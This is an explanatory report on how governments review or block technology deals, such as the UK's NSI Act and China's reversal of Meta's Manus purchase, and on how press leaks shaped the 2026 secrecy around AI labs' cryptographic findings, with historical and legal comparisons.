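Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, covers sales of companies and of assets, which can include designs, software and trade secrets. Buyers must get approval before they acquire more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, which include parts of AI. A deal completed without this approval is legally void. Ministers can also call in deals that didn't require notification for review, up to five years after completion.

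The first transaction British ministers blocked under the National Security and Investment (NSI) Act was a licence that the University of Manchester had agreed with Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. It would have let the company use SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, two image sensors that process pictures inside the chip, and make and sell products based on them. The parties did not have to notify the government because it was an asset deal, but they did so voluntarily, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, prohibited the licence on 20 July 2022.

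The published reasons take up only a few lines. The UK Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and that someone could use it to build capabilities that "may present national security risk". It does not describe those capabilities or mention any evidence about the buyer. Six months later, according to the department's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), ministers clarified the university's duties towards its employees and let it share the technology in some circumstances with ministers' agreement, but the ban on the licence remained.

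An American official would normally have to use export law to stop a similar licence from a university in Ohio, and would need to show that the technology was subject to control. The British minister had to consider only this one deal. The drawback of this flexibility is that researchers may not know the government objects to a contract until they have signed it.

### Meta and Manus

China went further and made the American company Meta give up a business it had already bought, the developer of Manus. Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research and coding. The developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After an investment led by the American firm Benchmark in 2025, it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move helped it avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to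 China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, and in the spring of 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", as quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

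Meta complied in stages. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again. Manus said it would delete what certain users had created since the day of Meta's purchase, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them. Even China Daily, a state newspaper, called such a reversal rare in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

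Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but China based its claim on the Chinese origins of the technology and the people. Meta's reasons for complying are not public. Its social networks are blocked in China, but it earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, so it had a lot to lose. The reversal returned the business, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned during months of working with Manus. A review before the deal closed would have prevented this, which is why CFIUS and the British government prefer to examine sensitive deals early.

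### American buyers and public offerings

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could not intervene if an American billionaire with no foreign partners bought a frontier AI company. Its powers apply only when the buyer is foreign, and no other American body conducts general security reviews of private company sales.

Competition law would stop some of these sales. The parties to a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can ask a court to block a merger that may substantially reduce competition. The officials would have a plausible case if Google tried to buy OpenAI, but a much weaker one if the buyer were an oil company or a private investment fund with no AI business, even if the NSA thought that buyer was careless with secrets.

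Security officials could pressure such a buyer through its dealings with the government. An agency normally must consent before a contractor can transfer a contract to a new owner, and it can withhold clearances from the new managers. The Pentagon could also threaten a supply-chain risk designation. These measures would make the company less valuable to the buyer but would not prohibit the sale. The emergency economic powers that presidents use for sanctions also require some foreign interest in the property.

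Proposed rules on American investment abroad would leave the same gap, because they would not cover the purchase of one American company by another. The US Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), open for comment until 7 December, would restrict deals between Americans and foreign companies that work on certain technologies.

Britain has largely closed this gap because its act applies to buyers of any nationality. In July 2022 ministers imposed conditions when Epiris, a British investment firm, bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. Congress could pass a similar law, though it would give officials a say in many ordinary American business deals. A president who disliked a buyer's politics could misuse that power.

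A public share offering is even harder to stop on security grounds. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. It can halt an offering over misleading statements, but it can't refuse one because the technology is dangerous or because foreigners might buy the shares. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, foreign investors could buy ordinary shares. CFIUS could intervene if one sought control or special access, though Anthropic's share structure prevents public shareholders from gaining control.

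Congress could instead cap foreign ownership, as RCA's charter did. Congress later set a 20 per cent limit on foreign shareholdings in the law on radio licences, and it limits foreigners to 25 per cent of the votes in American airlines. A cap gives companies and investors a clear rule, and the government does not have to review every purchase. But it would also restrict investors from allied countries, and it would not stop an unsuitable American buyer.

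### A demonstration during a sale

A company that demonstrates its technology while a sale is pending may get a better price, but it also gives officials a reason to intervene. Both happened to GE when it negotiated with Marconi. In 1915, before GE had built a 200-kilowatt alternator, the provisional terms priced one at about $100,000. In 1917 a smaller alternator performed well in tests, and the French and Italian governments asked about buying. That November GE quoted $127,000 plus a royalty for the larger machine, and became much less willing to give Marconi exclusive rights. Wartime inflation explains some of the increase, but GE was clearly in a stronger bargaining position.

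The alternators' success also attracted the Navy. At one point, the New Jersey station carried almost all transatlantic radio traffic after winter storms had brought down the aerials at other stations. Naval officers who had been interested in buying the machines began trying to control whom else GE could sell them to. Aitken links this interference directly to the alternators' success. Marconi's best chance to buy without interference had been in 1915, when GE could not yet guarantee that the machine would work.

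An AI company today would face a similar problem with timing. If it demonstrates a dangerous capability before it files with CFIUS, it can ask foreign bidders for a higher price, but the committee will consider the capability when it reviews the deal. If it hides the capability until CFIUS has cleared the sale, it risks losing the protection of the clearance, because the committee can reopen a case when the parties left out something important. If the company discovers the capability only after the clearance, CFIUS would have no clear ground for reopening the case, but the government could still use export law to stop the company from transferring the model to its new foreign owner.

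## Why press leaks complicate secrecy

A clearance rule or a request for silence works only while everyone who knows a secret keeps it. A leak usually reveals only part of the secret, such as that something exists or that officials are worried about it. The government then has to decide what to do next while rivals and markets are watching. In the week of 30 November 2026, reporters pieced together much of the discussion about code-breaking that American officials had been having with AI companies since the summer.

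### What a leak changes

A leak can tell rivals that a result is possible, which may be valuable to them even without the method. Suppose the head of a foreign laboratory thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a widely used cipher has a weakness the laboratory's models could find. A search would cost $50 million in computing and, if the weakness exists, would find it half the time. The search therefore has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, and the laboratory spends the money on something else. Then a newspaper reports that an American company has found a weakness in the cipher, without describing the method. If the head raises the estimate from 5 to 90 per cent, the same search has a 45 per cent chance of success.

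A leak matters less when rivals already suspect what it reveals. In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it credited to an internal model, and some leading cryptographers worried about where this would lead, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Foreign code-breakers could read the same results, so they presumably began to wonder about the implications for cryptography without needing a leak.

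Officials also find it hard to answer questions about a leak. If an agency denies false stories and stays silent about true ones, reporters soon learn what its silence means. In the 1970s the CIA faced this problem over the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the story. That reply works only if the agency gives it every time. The NSA did not respond when Reuters asked about its requests to AI companies, but Barrett found that it disputed the reports two days after the story appeared, so reporters may now be more likely to take its silence about a later story as a sign that the story is true.

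A press leak may alert people who depend on a threatened technology before they can protect it. For example, investors can sell within seconds of learning that banks' ciphers are vulnerable, so markets can react years before the banks have replaced them.

If officials then try to calm people, they may have to reveal part of the secret. By 5 December 2026 the public had heard that the newly found weaknesses were in ciphers now in use, that they did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and that they did not compromise RSA-2048, a common version of the best-known public-key cipher. Each reassurance was useful to the public, but it also helped rivals narrow their search for the weaknesses. Rivals could not fully rely on these reassurances, because a finding that doesn't break a cipher today may still be a step towards breaking it.

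### From 30 November to 6 December

Rumours were circulating before the first report. Some people online believed that Anthropic had broken RSA. Others thought AI models were close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. If so, most encryption might be breakable in principle. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) places the peak of this speculation in late November.

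On the evening of Monday 30 November, Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattice problems and The Information published *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The article reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, The Information had seen an internal message in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment. Chen had given the instruction in mid-November, so it had stayed inside the company for about two weeks. Readers now knew that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but not whether anyone had found a weakness or what part the NSA had played.

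On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries that "impact the security" of some ciphers now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum ciphers faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some used in websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. The officials did not name the companies or the weak ciphers, and it was unclear whether they meant Anthropic's lattice papers.

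This official warning gave foreign code-breakers more information than Monday's leak. The Information had revealed that one company feared a breakthrough, while the government confirmed that several companies had discoveries to report.

On Thursday 3 December, the *Financial Times* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies whose unpublished findings had prompted the warning, and reported that RSA-2048 was not compromised. The *New York Times* reported that some weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA began, the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research. It also reported that the agency had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards. Faisal, who relays both stories, notes that the account of the request rested on unnamed sources in one newspaper. The ciphers and the methods were still secret.

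Some coverage went well beyond the facts. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) described discoveries that "impact the security" of some systems as a completed break, although Tangermann acknowledged in the article that no company had announced one.

According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on Friday that Anthropic and OpenAI were still vulnerable to state hackers. From this and Thursday's reports, a foreign intelligence service could learn which companies held the findings and that their defences might be weak.

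On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses and that these discoveries had prompted the government's warning. They ruled out any link to the lattice papers but still withheld details including the affected systems, the models they had used and their methods (Alspach 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued a separate statement about cooperation with the companies. An unnamed American official told Axios, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending."

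On Sunday 6 December, Reuters also reported Google's pause and the NSA's proposals for clearances and a first look at findings, citing two unnamed people. Neither had been public before, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, which carried the Reuters story. The same day, Axios revealed that the private talks went back to the summer and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

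The reporting doesn't show that a leak forced the most important official step, the NSA's warning. VandeHei attributes the warning to the companies' private disclosures, and adds that it came sooner than even they had expected. None of the accounts attributes it to The Information's story. Pressure from public alarm is better documented for Saturday's statements, which Caputo and colleagues describe as an attempt to ease fears and avoid a repeat of the confused warnings earlier in the week. But those fears came from rumours, leaks and the government's own announcement, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

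The publicity also led companies to act. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed the government's advice. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, promised to move all its products and internal systems to post-quantum ciphers by 2027. Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla sped up their plans after Wednesday's announcement.

### Bitcoin's fall

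Bitcoin depends on public-key cryptography more directly than most investments do. Owners use digital signatures to prove that coins are theirs, so someone who could forge the signatures could spend other people's coins.

Bitcoin's price fell about 13 per cent on Thursday 3 December and touched $50,926, the lowest since August 2024, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares thought fears raised by the NSA's call explained a significant part of the selling. The price partly recovered, then dropped below $41,000 early on Saturday, in the steepest weekly fall since at least 2022. That was about half its level on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

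The warning can't explain all of that fall, because bitcoin had already lost more than a quarter of its value in the month before Thursday's selling. A coin cost roughly $82,000 in early November, since half of that level was about $41,000. When bitcoin recovered to $54,264.75 on Thursday, it was still down more than 8 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026), which implies a price of about $59,000 before that day's selling. The rumours may have contributed to the earlier decline, but traders were also worried about interest rates and other risks.

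Bitcoin's owners also had no quick defence, so the warning was mostly a reason to sell. A bank's managers can order a new cipher, but a change to bitcoin needs broad agreement among the people who run its network. Standard Chartered halved its forecast for bitcoin's price at the end of 2027 to $100,000, partly because it thought the need for agreement could slow the upgrade.

Secrecy creates a different unfairness in markets. Someone who knew about the findings in October could have bet against bitcoin before other investors knew of the danger. No report suggests that anyone did, but the risk grows as more people learn the secret and have to keep it longer.

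### The export letter, the testing framework and a draft

The June export order became public much faster than the code-breaking talks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic his letter on Friday 12 June, and the company announced the order that day. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Reuters had obtained the letter by Monday. Officials could hardly have kept the order secret anyway, since customers worldwide had lost access to two models.

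The leaked letter let readers compare the government's stated reason with Anthropic's. Anthropic had told the public about a jailbreak, but Lutnick had written about the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. On 18 June, four members of the House asked for the facts behind the military intelligence finding, though they could have learned of it from Anthropic or officials rather than from the leak. The leak didn't prevent a settlement. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the day Reuters published, and the restrictions ended two weeks later.

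The White House kept the text of its voluntary testing framework private for months. Officials finished it in August and had still not published it when CBS News asked about it in September. The framework was not classified and several companies had seen a draft, but only its main points reached the press.

The companies' incentives probably explain the difference better than the law does. Anthropic and its customers were losing business in June and wanted the order lifted. A company that had read the framework in August had little to gain by giving it to a reporter, because it wanted officials to treat its next model well and no customer had noticed anything missing.

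A company can also expose a secret by accident. In late March 2026 *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a publicly accessible store of unpublished web content. The draft described a large advance in capability and serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers. It formally announced the model on 7 April, less than two weeks later. The leak, caused by a setting in a publishing system, would have ended any official effort to keep the model's existence secret.

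### The Pentagon Papers

American law treats stopping publication very differently from punishing it afterwards. The leading case began on 13 June 1971, when the *New York Times* started to publish extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the study, had copied it and given it to the newspaper.

After the *Times* had published three instalments, the Nixon administration obtained a temporary court order that stopped it from publishing more. The *Washington Post* then began publishing its own extracts. The government took the *Post* to court too, but other newspapers printed further parts. An injunction binds the parties to a case, so the government had to seek a separate order against each newspaper while the information spread.

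On 30 June 1971 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not justified a ban on publishing the Pentagon Papers, but it did not rule that publication was lawful. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, wrote that newspapers could still be prosecuted after publishing, and pointed to criminal statutes that might apply. The government did not prosecute the newspapers.

Ellsberg did face trial, on charges that could have sent him to prison for more than a hundred years. In May 1973 the judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The courts never decided whether Ellsberg had committed a crime.

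### Sources, newspapers and company staff

The main U.S. law against leaks is the Espionage Act of 1917. Part of it, section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, forbids passing "information relating to the national defense" to anyone not entitled to receive it. The wording is broad enough to cover reporters as well as officials, but prosecutors have used the law mostly against sources. In 2018, for example, the NSA contractor Reality Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a secret report to a news site, but the government did not charge the site.

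Congress added a stricter provision on codes in 1950. Section 798 makes it a crime to knowingly publish classified information about American or foreign government codes, the equipment used for them, or communications intelligence. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The section explicitly covers publication, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the publisher meant to harm the country. A story about code-breaking is therefore riskier for a newspaper than a story about most other secrets, but the government has never convicted an American newspaper under this section.

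A leak about an AI company may fall outside these laws, depending on who the source is and where the information came from:

| Who reveals the secret | What restricts them | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| An official or contractor with a clearance | A signed secrecy agreement and the Espionage Act | Loss of clearance and job, and possibly prosecution |
| A company employee without a clearance | A confidentiality agreement and trade secret law | Dismissal or a lawsuit by the company |
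| A newspaper | The Espionage Act, subject to the First Amendment | No penalty so far, though the law leaves room for one |

Chen's message to his researchers was a company document. Whoever showed it to The Information may have broken a promise to OpenAI, but there is no public sign that the message contained government secrets. Courts have generally read "information relating to the national defense" to mean information the government itself has tried to keep secret, so section 793 would be hard to apply to this leak.

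Section 798 could raise a harder question, which no court has had to decide. It defines classified information as material that a government agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution and, unlike the executive order on classification, doesn't mention ownership. A prosecutor might argue that the NSA could therefore designate a company's finding about a cipher. The defence would answer that an agency can't designate what the executive order gives it no power to classify, and that a cipher used by the whole internet isn't a code "of the United States or any foreign government".

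A researcher who accepts one of the NSA's proposed clearances would sign a secrecy agreement with the government and could go to prison for disclosing what officials share. The FBI could then investigate some leaks from an AI company that would otherwise be left to the company's lawyers. Reuters' sources did not give this as a reason for the proposal, but it would be one of its larger effects.

### Secrets that are already in the newspaper

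Under Executive Order 13526, classified information that leaks to the press stays classified until an official with the proper authority declassifies it. The Pentagon Papers were published in 1971, but the government did not fully declassify them until June 2011.

A secret can stay classified after it leaks to the press. A foreign government that reads a leaked report can't be sure that it is accurate or complete, and declassifying every leaked secret would show that government which reports to trust. If leaks led to declassification, a disloyal official could also declassify a document by handing it to a reporter.

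Leaked information can remain classified, and people with clearances must still protect it. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House warned federal employees not to read the documents on unclassified government computers. If officials gave AI researchers clearances and classified a code-breaking result, those researchers could not discuss it even after a newspaper had printed it. Cryptographers at universities could debate the story freely, but without corrections from the people best able to make them.

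### The Chicago Tribune in 1942

Prosecuting a leak can draw the enemy's attention to a secret it had missed. On 7 June 1942, as the Battle of Midway ended, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. The article's detailed list of Japanese ships closely matched a secret dispatch. Stanley Johnston, who wrote the article, had travelled home on a naval transport with officers who had access to that dispatch.

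The dispatch came from decoded Japanese messages. Although the article did not mention code-breaking, a careful reader in Tokyo might have worked out how the Americans knew so much. If Japan had then replaced its main naval code, the U.S. Navy would have lost one of its greatest advantages in the war.

Officials were furious, and the government asked William Mitchell, a former attorney general, to lead the case. In August, the Justice Department announced that a grand jury would investigate. To justify a trial, Mitchell had to show the jurors why the article was dangerous, but the Navy refused to let its officers explain that they had been reading Japanese messages. Without that evidence, the grand jury declined to charge anybody.

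The investigation gave the article far more publicity. Later that month a congressman attacked the *Tribune* on the floor of the House and said that the Navy had broken a Japanese code. Japan changed its naval code that summer, but it changed its codes regularly, and historians have found no good evidence that the article was the cause. The Japanese seem to have missed both the article and the repeated hints that it mattered.

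The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 made it easier for prosecutors to protect secrets at trial. It lets a judge examine secret evidence in advance and allow the government to give the defence a summary instead. But the charge itself can still suggest that a leaked story is true. If prosecutors accused a reporter under section 798 of revealing a weakness in a particular cipher, they would have to maintain that the information was classified, which would give a rival that had doubted the story good reason to believe it.

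### Investigating a leak

The Justice Department can try to identify a source by obtaining a reporter's telephone and email records. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland largely stopped this for reporters doing ordinary newsgathering. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that protection in April 2025. Prosecutors can again seek reporters' records and testimony in leak cases, though the rules call for senior approval and narrow requests, normally after other methods have failed.

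Agents can also search a journalist's home. A 1980 law generally protects reporters' unpublished material from search warrants, but it makes an exception for reporters suspected of a crime, expressly including offences that involve secret defence information. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. A magistrate judge later decided that the court would review the devices itself rather than let the government search them.

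The government's powers to investigate leaks may frighten sources, but it uses them after the story is published. They also apply only to crimes, and breaking a confidentiality agreement with an AI company is not necessarily a crime. The company would often find the source faster because it can search its own message logs without a judge's approval. It can then dismiss the employee, although a public dismissal may confirm that the leak was real.

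Officials can sometimes prevent publication by asking. In late 2004 the Bush administration persuaded the *New York Times* to hold a story about warrantless NSA eavesdropping, and the newspaper waited about a year. An editor is more likely to agree if officials explain the harm, but that usually requires telling the editor more of the secret.

### Why the secret held for months

The code-breaking talks of 2026 also show that a secret can last for a while. VandeHei writes that this one "held for months". When it came out, reporters learned who was involved and what officials wanted, but not how the attacks worked or which ciphers they affected.

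A secret is probably much harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. The secret then has about a 78 per cent chance of surviving for five months if 50 people know it, and less than a 1 per cent chance if 1,000 people do. These figures are only an illustration, because real people influence one another and some secrets are much more tempting to reveal than others. But they suggest why the NSA reportedly wanted any further research to stay with a small team.

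Chen's instruction shows how hard it is to limit how many people know a secret. To stop researchers from working on cryptography, OpenAI had to tell many of them that the subject had become sensitive. In the 1970s, the NSA could refuse to tell Martin Hellman which topics worried it, but a company has to name the subject to its own staff, and someone may repeat it.

The method behind a discovery is easier to keep secret than the discovery itself. A source can reveal the discovery in one sentence, and a reporter can check it with a second source. Someone revealing an attack on a cipher has to understand or copy pages of mathematics, and most people who know the attack exists can do neither. The joint statement confirmed the discovery without making the attack much easier to reproduce. Governments can therefore still gain time by keeping the method secret after the discovery leaks, though some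 AI methods are short enough to explain in a phone call.

### Warning people without helping attackers

People who rely on a weak cipher have a strong interest in knowing about it. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Changing ciphers can't protect medical or diplomatic messages that have already been collected, so the longer the weakness stays secret, the more adversaries may eventually be able to read.

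The warning also changed the timetable. An order Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2030 to change the ciphers that protect keys on their most important systems, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to finish. An official who knew only those dates could reasonably have left much of the work for later budgets.

In cryptography, unusually, officials can recommend the remedy without describing the flaw, because organisations should move to the same post-quantum standards whichever older cipher is weak. Repairing an ordinary software flaw often reveals it, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one. The NSA's list of methods to remove may also have helped by hiding a weak cipher among several others, if a weak one was on it. But without knowing which cipher is weak, a company with thousands of systems can't tell which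 to repair first.

Anthropic handled its lattice papers in a more orderly way. It showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government, then published them so that others could check the mathematics. This was easier because the attack needed a quantum computer that nobody has. If attackers could exploit a weakness sooner, the company would have to withhold the method for longer. Outside experts bound to secrecy could check it in the meantime, so the public would not have to trust the company or wait for a leak.

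Some leaks were riskier than others. A report that names a weak cipher helps attackers decide where to search, and one that explains the method could let them skip the search. The reports that the NSA had asked for pauses and was considering clearances contained no mathematics. Foreign laboratories could learn from them that their American competitors had slowed down, which was of some use. But the reports also gave researchers, customers and Congress their first chance to argue about rules that officials had discussed only with the companies.
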